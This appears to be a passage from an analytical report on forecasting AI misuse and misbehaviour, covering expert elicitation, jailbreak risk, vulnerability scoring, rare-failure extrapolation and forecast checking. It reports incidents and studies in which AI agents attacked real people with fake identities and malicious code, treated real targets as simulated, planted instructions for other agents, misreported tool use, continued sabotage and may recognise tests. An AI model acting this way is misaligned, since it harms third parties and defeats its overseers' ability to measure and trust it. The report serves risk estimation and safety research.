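Most of the ranges in the chain have to come from experts. Structured expert judgement is a set of rules for questioning them, meant to keep the first or most senior speaker from determining the group's answer. The SaferAI team used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts answer alone, discuss their answers and reasons as a group, and then answer alone again. The analyst combines the second answers.

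For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two ends. Asking for confidence last lets them choose a natural range instead of constructing a 90% range, which most people find hard. Suppose an expert's best guess is that 10% of informed actors would prefer the technique, with a range of 5% to 20% and 60% confidence in that range. To make this comparable with other answers, a simple method multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives a 90% range of 2.5% to 25%. The expert never stated this wider range, which follows from the scaling convention.

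Experts will answer different questions unless the one they are given is as specific as a well-formed forecast. The SaferAI team also had to define how capable the attackers' AI was, so it used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and asked what would happen if a particular task was the hardest the AI could reliably solve. For the invented report, the provider should choose different experts for different steps. Jailbreak testers can judge how often the technique works, but investigators who have read banned users' conversations know more about what attackers want.

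Getting estimates from an expert panel takes a lot of time. For one ransomware scenario, each of the SaferAI team's experts had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability. That made 50 sets of numbers in each of two rounds. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. A provider with a new jailbreak report can't wait weeks for a panel, but it could run one every few months on broad questions, such as how many actors want each kind of help, and reuse the answers.

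The method used to combine experts' answers affects the result. If three experts give 2%, 10% and 40%, the ordinary average is 17%, the median is 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to the highest number, is also about 10%. The ordinary average suits cases where one expert is probably right but nobody knows which. The SaferAI team's simulation follows this logic by picking one expert at random for each run and using all of that expert's estimates. The analyst should choose a method before the answers arrive.

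The analyst can also give better forecasters more weight. In the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows. They get more weight if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as it should and if those ranges are narrow. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared these performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies, using some test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the forecasts. Performance weights did better in 26 studies. The comparison covers only questions with known answers, and Cooke was testing his own method. For jailbreaks, a provider could draw test questions from closed investigations, such as how many of the 20 techniques reported last year turned up in a banned account.

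In the SaferAI results, panel experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. The chain for the invented report depends on one of these hard-to-estimate quantities, the number of actors, and treats it as known to be 50. With 10 actors the answer would be 3%, and with 250 it would be 53%.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as people unsure of their answer should. The correlation between disagreement and range width averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some were far from the consensus and still confident. One expert gave a figure one third of the starting value, even though the question was how much AI would add. The discussion round should catch mistakes like this, but evidently missed some.

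The team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its probabilities stayed within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but that is poor evidence of accuracy because all five were the same model.

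Nobody yet knows which group was closer to the truth, because there are no outcomes to compare with the estimates. In one small test, the SaferAI team sent a reviewer 12 probabilities after secretly falsifying three, and he objected to all three. This suggests that a competent reviewer will notice an implausible number, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study that used similar methods, cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of expert estimates for power plants as a successful precedent. But pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to check parts of those estimates against records, whereas there are hardly any records of attackers' preferences.

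### The form of the answer

The provider could report the result for the invented jailbreak as a probability with a range, a broad band or an evidence category.

An estimate can be stated as a probability with a range, such as "14% over 90 days, plausibly 3% to 50%". This form is defensible if the event is well defined and others can inspect the inputs. Unlike a word such as "significant", a numerical probability can be checked against events over many forecasts. It can also be compared with the cost of acting. Suppose the emergency change would cost $100,000 in lost business and a malicious use would cause about $1 million in damage. Acting is then cheaper if the probability is above 10%. This comparison should use the average over the whole range, about 18%, which is higher than the middle estimate because the range extends further above 14% than below it. The provider should therefore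 make the change, though the range includes probabilities below 10%, at which waiting would be cheaper.

Broad bands suit an outside analyst who can't see the provider's records. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose method Murray and colleagues describe, multiply the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that harm follows. They place the result in bands that span orders of magnitude. Bands avoid false precision, but a trivial correction can move a result near a border into another band. With bands of under 1%, 1–10%, 10–50% and over 50%, the invented report's range covers two, and the analyst should report both instead of picking the one that contains 14%.

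An evidence category records what people know now and makes no forecast. The best-developed example is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision method for software flaws. The guide published by CISA (2022) has three exploitation values:

- None: there is no evidence of active exploitation and no public demonstration of how to exploit the flaw.
- Public PoC (proof of concept): working attack code is public, or the method of attack is well known.
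- Active: credible public reporting shows that attackers have used the flaw in the wild.

A decision tree combines this value with how easily attackers can automate the exploit, how much control it gives them, and its effect on the organisation's mission and the public. The organisation doesn't have to agree on a percentage. The tree leads to one of four responses, in order of increasing urgency: Track, Track*, Attend and Act. For a flaw that attackers can automate, with total control and a medium effect on mission and public, the response is Track if there is no evidence of exploitation, Track* after a public demonstration and Act once exploitation is active.

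CISA states that the exploitation value doesn't predict future exploitation, and it asks analysts to date their answers. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* adds that the value can change at any time as new evidence appears. The documentation quoted in Risk Based Prioritization's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* suggests adding a predictive system such as EPSS.

US federal agencies now have to use a simplified version. The directive that CISA issued in June 2026 asks whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and whether it gives partial or total control. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out all 16 combinations, including these:

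| On CISA's list? | Exposed? | Automatable? | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Partial or total | Next major upgrade |

Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* notes that the three exploitation values have been reduced to a yes or no. Agencies had until 9 August to update their procedures and have until 7 December to start working to these deadlines. The directive covers civilian agencies and doesn't bind contractors, though agencies must review their contracts, according to the law firm alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). A flaw that isn't on the list can still have a three-day deadline if it is exposed, automatable and gives total control, so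 a missing record doesn't count as proof of safety.

Resilient Cyber reports that OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a draft standard for rating flaws in AI systems, has integrated SSVC's decision trees. But SSVC's exploitation categories fit jailbreaks badly. SSVC has no value for "unknown", so analysts have to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which CISA says requires reliable historical evidence. That evidence doesn't exist for jailbreaks. The invented technique would be rated "none" because nobody has published it and no abuse has surfaced, although the chain gives a 14% chance of malicious use within 90 days. Any jailbreak that someone has posted, or that relies on a well-known trick such as a false pretext, would count as a public demonstration, so the middle category would hold most of the jailbreaks that attackers use and many that they ignore.

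Evidence categories are still defensible when a decision has to be made within hours, or when nobody can name a reference class. For jailbreaks they need a fourth value, "unknown", for cases where nobody who could see the abuse has looked. An analyst should also keep the category separate from the forecast. Mell and Spring propose a combined score for software flaws that takes the highest of the EPSS score, the estimated probability of past exploitation, and 1.0 if the flaw is on a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. This suits a repair queue because it moves every suspicious flaw up, but the score mixes past and future exploitation, so it is no longer the probability of exploitation in the next 30 days.

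### Catastrophic harms

Suppose the reported technique helped with a biological weapon, and none of 40 comparable techniques had led to an attack. The resulting upper bound of 7% is useless here, because nobody would accept a chance of a mass-casualty attack anywhere near that high. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an analyst would need about 30,000 comparable techniques, none of which had led to an attack. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. But most of that record comes from years when attackers had weaker AI systems or none, so the bound may not hold for current models.

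Aviation regulators face a similar problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. No manufacturer can observe a new design for that long, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. The chain of conditional probabilities estimates the likelihood that a jailbreak will be exploited in a similar way, but its inputs are guesses about what people will do rather than test results.

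A very low result from such a chain is a poor guide to the actual risk, because the chain may omit a route to the harm. If the steps multiply to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analyst overlooked a route with a 1% probability of success, that route alone adds one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. The SaferAI models set the probability of unmodelled routes to zero for simplicity. Their ranges also cover only uncertainty about the average loss, not the possibility of a rare, enormous one, which the team recommends modelling separately.

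The provider can learn more from precursors, the earlier and more frequent steps towards a catastrophe, such as accounts that repeatedly ask for help with enhancing a pathogen. Twenty such accounts in a year would be a reason to raise the estimate, even with no attacks. The provider should also decide on a response that doesn't depend on the likelihood estimate. If one successful use could kill thousands of people, even a probability of 0.1% means several expected deaths, and no plausible panel could show that the true probability is low enough to ignore.

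Under such a rule, an emergency change to a biology classifier also blocks vaccine researchers. The provider can limit this harm by applying the rule only to jailbreaks with a substantial capability gain, which its testers can measure before any attack.

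## Estimating misbehaviour that no attacker causes

The estimate for the invented jailbreak began with 50 people who might want what it offered. When a model misbehaves on its own, nobody chooses the flaw or compares it with a free toolkit, so the calculation doesn't include attacker interest. The likelihood depends on how often the model misbehaves per run (one task, from the first instruction until the agent stops) and on the number of runs.

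Misbehaviour that no attacker causes can be estimated the way accidents are. An airline regulator multiplies the accident rate per flight hour by the hours flown, without considering intent. EPSS is a poor model here, because its most useful inputs, such as published attack code, describe the resources available to attackers.

### From a rate per run to a number of failures

If a model fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the expected number of failures in N runs is N × p. A model that fails once in 100,000 runs and is run a million times a day fails ten times a day on average. As with other common events, the useful forecast is then how many failures will occur and how serious they will be.

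Suppose a developer tests a model in 10,000 runs and sees no failures. The upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs, so the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. With a million daily runs, that would mean up to 300 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would need about 3 million test runs without a failure.

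Runs also differ in length. A one-line answer and an agent's three-day programming job both count as one run, but the job has far more chances to go wrong. For example, if an agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each hour, it would have a 0.01% chance of failing in a one-hour test and about a 0.5% chance in a 50-hour job. A developer who tests only short runs should therefore report the failure rate per hour, though applying that rate to longer runs assumes that later hours are no riskier than the first.

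### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A test without failures still gives some information about how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer thousands of times and a harmful one once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A developer can measure it by repeating the prompt many times or, for a specific answer, by reading the probability the model assigns to those words.

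Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the method estimates how bad the worst prompt will be in a larger set. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extending the line gives a forecast for sets too large to test. This works if each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Here is an invented example:

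| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Between the measured rows, the probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast assumes it shrinks by a third again at each step, to 2.67 and then 1.78. Although no prompt in the test was likely to produce a visible failure, the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to fail about once in every 60 attempts.

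Jones and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test the method on model misbehaviour. Each question offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as gaining power, avoiding being shut down or copying the model's own weights elsewhere. They had a model write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give an assistant its role. From a test sample of up to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of the misaligned action across as many as 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler statistical method. On questions where no prompt in the test sample had made the model favour the misaligned action, the average errors were 14 points for their method and 18 for the simpler one.

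The method did less well in a larger experiment on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. The forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. These large misses involved very small probabilities. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error because it falsely reassures the developer.

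Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. With 10,000 test prompts, that range covers a day of a million prompts but not a year of such days, which is 36,500 times the size of the test. They also drew the test and "deployment" prompts from the same source, so the experiments measure only the effect of scale. For the forecast to hold in real use, users' prompts would have to resemble the test prompts.

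### Replaying real conversations before release

One way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The team samples recent conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader looks for each type of misbehaviour in the replies, and the share of replies containing that type is the forecast. After release, the team checks the forecast by running the same grader on real traffic.

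The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026, and 20 types of unwanted behaviour, from forbidden content to deceiving users about tool use. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate in real use. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

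In the team's test on GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The replays were closer for 11 of the 20 types of misbehaviour, but their average score was no better. They helped mainly where rates had changed, and were closer for 8 of the 11 types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An analyst with no time for replays could start from the previous model's rates, but would learn of a new problem only after release.

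The largest miss involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, and estimate that without those differences their worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

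Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses, giving it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and access to read-only network services. A model asked to pick the real transcript was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to chance. This test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, so it is weak evidence of how customers' agents would behave.

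Williams and colleagues note that a failure which occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a replay of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). Applying the extrapolation method of Jones and colleagues to replayed conversations might help, since the replays would provide realistic prompts and the extrapolation would estimate failure rates at a larger scale, but neither team tried this.

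### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has published one of the few cases with counts of both failures and runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated computer networks in July 2026, asking each agent to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

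The intervals below use the same Bayesian method as those for the 40 techniques, with a flat prior. The number of runs for Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate per run | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.7% to 14% |
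| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5% to 14% |

The overall figure of 8% is an average that depends on the mix of models. The rows for single models are more useful, although the intervals for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap slightly.

The table counts runs because the 19 actions weren't separate events. AISI writes that they "clustered into a few connected behaviours", mostly one sustained effort by a single agent. Creating an identity and writing to the maintainer, for example, both followed from an agent's decision to attack the software project. Dividing 19 by 122 would give 16%, which is neither the share of runs that went wrong nor the number of bad decisions. A rate per run can also be multiplied by expected use, because a run is what a user starts.

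Even the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the table shows. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs in each related group and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With an invented group size of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, and the 43 Mythos 5 runs are equivalent to about 15 independent runs with 3 failures. This widens the interval from 11–35% to 7–46%.

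### Why 21% is not a deployment rate

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. Neither model was commercially available in that form. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

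To estimate the failure rate in deployment from the test, an analyst would need to know what share of real runs resemble the test and how often the others fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 deployed runs involves a hard hacking task with open internet access, that the agent misbehaves in 21% of those, and that classifiers stop 95% of the attempts. These runs would produce about one failure per million deployed runs. If only 1 in 100,000 of the remaining runs fail, they would add about ten more. In this example, most failures come from ordinary tasks, which AISI's exercise didn't test.

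The rate also depends on what has already happened in a run. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic restarted the most serious run from a point just before the attack. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays. When the researchers added remarks about the risk to real people to the model's earlier reasoning, the share fell to 13%. Once it had started an attack, the model abandoned it unprompted in only 2% of cases. The 83% applies only to runs that have reached that point, so it must be multiplied by the far lower probability of reaching it to estimate how often the attack occurs.

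### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its failure rate in tests will misrepresent its failure rate in real use, however many runs the developer adds. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 99–100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The share of replayed conversations it classified as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real ones. These results show what the model can detect when asked, but they don't prove that it noticed the tests while taking them or changed its behaviour as a result.

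In the worst case, the model suppresses the behaviour whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of 10,000 clean test runs, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in deployment, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100.

An agent that believes its targets are part of an exercise may attack them more readily than it would attack real people, which can also raise the measured rate. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports AISI's finding that Mythos 5's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated to justify its actions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent judged that the website it was using was probably real but seems to have concluded that the developers it contacted belonged to the exercise. The model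 also continued in tests where it had been told repeatedly that the people were real, so belief in a simulation can't fully explain its behaviour.

This affects how we judge whether newer models are safer. In the same replays, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began attacks between 0% and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. If better training explains it, the rate in real use has probably fallen too, but if awareness does, the replays are little evidence about real use.

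Making tests harder to recognise would help settle the question. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether coding assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, using scenarios that the models couldn't reliably tell from real deployment. In tests that included Mythos Preview, AISI found no sabotage that a model started on its own. When a transcript already contained the beginning of a sabotage attempt, Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI cautions that models are becoming more aware of tests, which makes the absence of self-started sabotage less reassuring.

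### New uses and clustered incidents

A misbehaviour rate measured on last month's tasks may not apply to next month's. Users give a more capable model longer jobs and more permissions, which the old conversations don't include. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic had added a 24-hour review before wider internal use of that model, but saw the most concerning behaviour only afterwards, in monitored use. Long runs with network access were hard to test in that time.

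Incidents also tend to share a cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four occurred in tests built by the same partner, which had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. Such a mistake affects every run in the same set-up, so the number of set-ups may matter more than the number of runs.

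Quiet periods are less informative when incidents cluster. Suppose a product averages 12 incidents a year. If they occur independently, the chance of a month with none is about 37%. If they come in three clusters of four, the chance is about 78%, so a developer who sees one clean month after changing a safeguard has learned very little.

### What provider monitoring could supply

Unlike an attack carried out with copied text, an agent's misbehaviour usually leaves a record on the provider's servers, because the transcript includes the model's actions. The provider also knows how many runs there were, so it could calculate the rate of misbehaviour per run from its logs.

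Anthropic's review shows how hard it is to choose the denominator. Anthropic first examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents, or about 2 per 100,000 runs. That is roughly 4,000 times lower than AISI's 8%, but AISI had given every agent internet access and counted a wider range of actions. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Dividing 4 by 481 million would give a meaninglessly low rate, because most of those runs had no opportunity to fail in this way. The useful denominator is the number of runs that the faulty set-up exposed to the internet.

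Most published figures come from one-off reviews. Williams and colleagues give rates for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but their data exclude business customers, the API and the coding agent Codex, where misbehaviour could do more damage. A regular series would be more useful to forecasters if it gave the number of runs by type of task, length and permissions, and the number with confirmed misbehaviour. If it also gave the share of deliberately planted failures that the monitoring caught, analysts could correct the rate for missed cases.

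Outside investigators can check such counts. Anthropic has given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks to investigate the four incidents.

A gradual release would also produce better evidence than more testing. If a provider sends 1% of its million daily runs to a new model, it observes 300,000 real runs in 30 days. If effective monitoring finds no failures in them, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, or ten failures a day at full scale. The early users have to resemble the rest, and a provider that starts with its most trusted customers will probably underestimate the rate.

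### When an attacker provokes the misbehaviour

Prompt injection requires both kinds of estimate, because an attacker causes the misbehaviour. The rate of successful injections per run is the share of runs in which the model reads planted instructions multiplied by the chance that it follows them. The share depends largely on attackers' interest, but developers can measure the chance by testing. In the tests of hidden instructions from public web pages, closed models followed them in 0.6% of trials. If models read such a page in 1 in 10,000 runs (an invented share), there would be 0.6 successful injections per million runs. Attackers can keep revising their instructions until some work, so a rate measured on existing pages may be too low.

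A model that resists attacks may still misbehave on its own. In the system card for Mythos 5, published before AISI's tests, Anthropic reported that the model had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic also warned of occasional reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and AISI saw such actions in July with no attacker involved. A developer therefore needs to forecast unprovoked misbehaviour separately from successful attacks.

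Misbehaviour that no attacker causes can also be an attack on another model. In AISI's runs, an agent that nobody had told to attack tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. If one of those systems had followed them, that would have been a successful prompt injection.

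## Checking an estimate when most outcomes are hidden

Suppose a provider forecasts a 14% chance that someone will use a jailbreak maliciously within 90 days, and nobody does. That outcome doesn't show whether the forecast was good, because a 14% chance is consistent with either result. Judging a forecaster requires comparing many past forecasts with what happened to each flaw. For AI flaws, there are usually few forecasts to compare and some abuse goes unrecorded, so a test can make a forecaster look much better or worse than they are.

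### What a Brier score can hide

The Brier score, the mean squared error of a set of probabilities, reflects both calibration (whether the probabilities match the observed rates) and ranking quality (whether exploited flaws get higher scores than unexploited ones).

As the EPSS figures showed, a low Brier score is weak evidence of a useful forecast when exploitation is rare. If attackers exploit 25 of 1,000 flaws, a forecaster that gives every flaw a probability of 2.5% scores about 0.024. It is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose which flaw to fix first. The table compares it with two other invented forecasters. Both give a higher probability to the same 100 flaws, 20 of which attackers exploit, than to the other 900, five of which they exploit.

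| Forecaster | Calibration | Exploited flaws among its 100 highest scores | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% for every flaw | Perfect | 2 or 3 of 25, by luck | 0.0244 |
| 20% for 100 flaws, 0.56% for the rest | Perfect | 20 of 25 | 0.0210 |
| 10% for 100 flaws, 0.28% for the rest | Half the true rates | 20 of 25 | 0.0220 |

The second forecaster is far more useful than the first, yet its Brier score is only 14% lower. The third gives probabilities half as high as they should be and still beats the lazy forecaster. Any report of a Brier score should therefore include the lazy forecaster's score on the same flaws. EPSS version 3 beat the lazy forecaster by a wide margin in such a comparison.

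Whether calibration matters depends on how people use the scores. A team that works through flaws from the highest score down needs only a good ranking, so the second and third forecasters would serve it equally well. A developer that makes an emergency change whenever the probability is above 15% would fix 100 flaws using the second forecaster's probabilities and none using the third's. Empirical Security similarly considers EPSS's calibration especially important for organisations that feed the scores into quantitative risk models.

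### How little five known cases can settle

In another invented example, a provider knows of five abused techniques, and a predictor had ranked four of them in its top tenth. The predictor seems to catch 80% of abused techniques, but with the same flat prior as the earlier estimates, the 95% interval runs from 36% to 96%. Another predictor that caught two of the five has an interval of 12% to 78%, so the two intervals mostly overlap.

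Testing both predictors on the same five techniques doesn't help much, because techniques that both catch or both miss don't show which predictor is better. If the higher-scoring predictor caught everything the other did, they differ on only two techniques. A fair coin comes up heads twice in a row a quarter of the time, so luck could easily explain the difference.

The number of known cases needed to tell a good predictor from a worse one depends on how much they differ. Suppose a good predictor catches 80% of abused techniques and a mediocre one catches 50% for the same amount of work. If the test uses 20 known cases and requires a predictor to catch at least 15, the good predictor would pass about 80% of the time and the mediocre one about 2% of the time. Telling 80% from 65% takes about 80 cases. If known abuse affects 7.5% of techniques, as in the earlier example (3 in 40), a provider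 would have to follow about 270 techniques to collect 20 cases.

Calibration is just as hard to check. If 40 techniques each have a true 10% probability of being exploited, there is a 97% chance that attackers will exploit between one and eight of them. Observed rates anywhere from 2.5% to 20% are therefore compatible with perfect calibration.

A tester with few cases can fix the cut-off and the measure of success before looking at the outcomes, since with five cases some cut-off will nearly always make a forecaster look good. The tester can also check the forecaster on something more common, such as how many accounts will try each technique next month, because those outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers. A forecaster that fails this second test is unlikely to do better on malicious use, but one that passes may only be good at predicting what curious users will try.

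### When the test itself misleads

Some features record abuse that has already happened instead of predicting it. The number of reports about a jailbreak, a classifier built to block it, and its entry in a severity scale may all come after the first abuse. EPSS had a mild version of this problem when it used presence on CISA's list as a feature. The signs are scores that rise only after abuse has begun, or results that get much worse when the tester removes one feature.

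To keep later information out of the test, the tester should rebuild every input as it stood on the day of the forecast. This includes ratings, because the Frontier Model Forum's baseline moves as models improve and, as Tom's Hardware points out, a rating of zero in 2026 may not mean the same as one in 2028. If the predictor uses a language model, its training text may include news of the abuse, so the tester should use only cases that came to light after the training data ends.

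Fixing flaws because they scored high can make a good predictor look useless. Suppose a predictor gives 20 flaws a 30% chance of being exploited and another 80 a 5% chance. The provider fixes the 20 within a day, and attackers exploit one of them. They also exploit four of the 80. The exploitation rate is 5% in both groups, although the predictor may have been right about what would have happened without the fixes. A tester can spot this by checking whether the provider fixed high-scoring flaws faster.

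Counting exploitation per day of exposure corrects part of the error. Providers of hosted models can also count malicious accounts that try a technique after it is blocked, since a failed attempt still shows that somebody wanted the result. If such accounts tried six of the 20 blocked techniques, that would be consistent with the score of 30%. This count will understate interest once word spreads that a technique no longer works. Providers could also block low-harm techniques in random order, so that the score doesn't affect how long each one stays open.

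Attackers may also react to published scores. If they turn to low-scoring flaws because defenders neglect them, exploitation would rise just below the threshold that defenders use. If they try a technique because it scored high, exploitation would rise among high-scoring flaws soon after publication. To test for these effects, the publisher can withhold a random half of the scores and compare how often attackers exploit flaws with the same score when it is published and when it is withheld. For jailbreaks, it may be safer to publish no individual scores. The forecaster could instead give dated forecasts to a third party, which would publish the overall results later.

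An error is hardest to notice when the predictor and the record of abuse miss the same things. Suppose criminals abuse 20 techniques, and the provider's classifier detects the ten with familiar wording. The predictor, trained on the classifier's earlier detections, flags nine of those ten and only one of the others. The provider measures a success rate of 90%, but the true rate is 50%. More data from the same classifier won't reveal the problem.

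Cases found without the classifier can help show whether the predictor has only learned what the classifier detects. These cases might come from a victim's complaint, a police investigation or a security company's analysis of a break-in. If the predictor does much worse on them, it has probably learned only what the classifier detects. Investigators can also review a random sample of accounts that the classifier did not flag, but this takes a lot of work. If one unflagged account in 10,000 is malicious, they would have to review 30,000 accounts to find three on average. Limiting the sample to accounts that do related tasks, such as writing exploits, would mean fewer reviews but miss abuse elsewhere.

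### Estimating hidden cases from two records

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation can estimate how many abused techniques nobody has found. Suppose provider A confirms malicious use of 12 techniques, provider B confirms 10, and 4 techniques are on both lists (all invented). A found 4 of B's 10, so A seems to find about 40% of abused techniques. If A's 12 are 40% of the total, the total is 30:

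total ≈ 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together the two providers know of 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 techniques, so about 12 remain hidden. The 40% is also an estimate of A's chance of detecting an abused technique, which is part of the reporting probability needed to correct the starting rate for a new flaw.

The result is rough because it depends heavily on the four matches. With three matches the total would be 40, and with five it would be 24. A standard 95% interval runs from about 20 to about 50. Matching also requires both providers to use the same names. If reviewers miss one shared technique because the companies describe it differently, the estimate rises from 30 to 40 even though the true total is the same.

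The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a technique more or less likely to be on the other. Shared intelligence breaks this assumption. Suppose A tips off B, and B then confirms three more of A's techniques that B would otherwise have missed. B now has 13 techniques, 7 of them also on A's list, and the estimate falls to 12 × 13 / 7, or about 22. The providers still know of 18 techniques between them and about 12 remain hidden, but the estimated number of hidden techniques is now only about four.

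The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its member AI companies have exchanged security vulnerabilities and repositories of jailbreaks under a confidential agreement. It doesn't report how many of a member's confirmed abuse cases began with a tip, and without that number nobody can tell how far the lists depend on one another.

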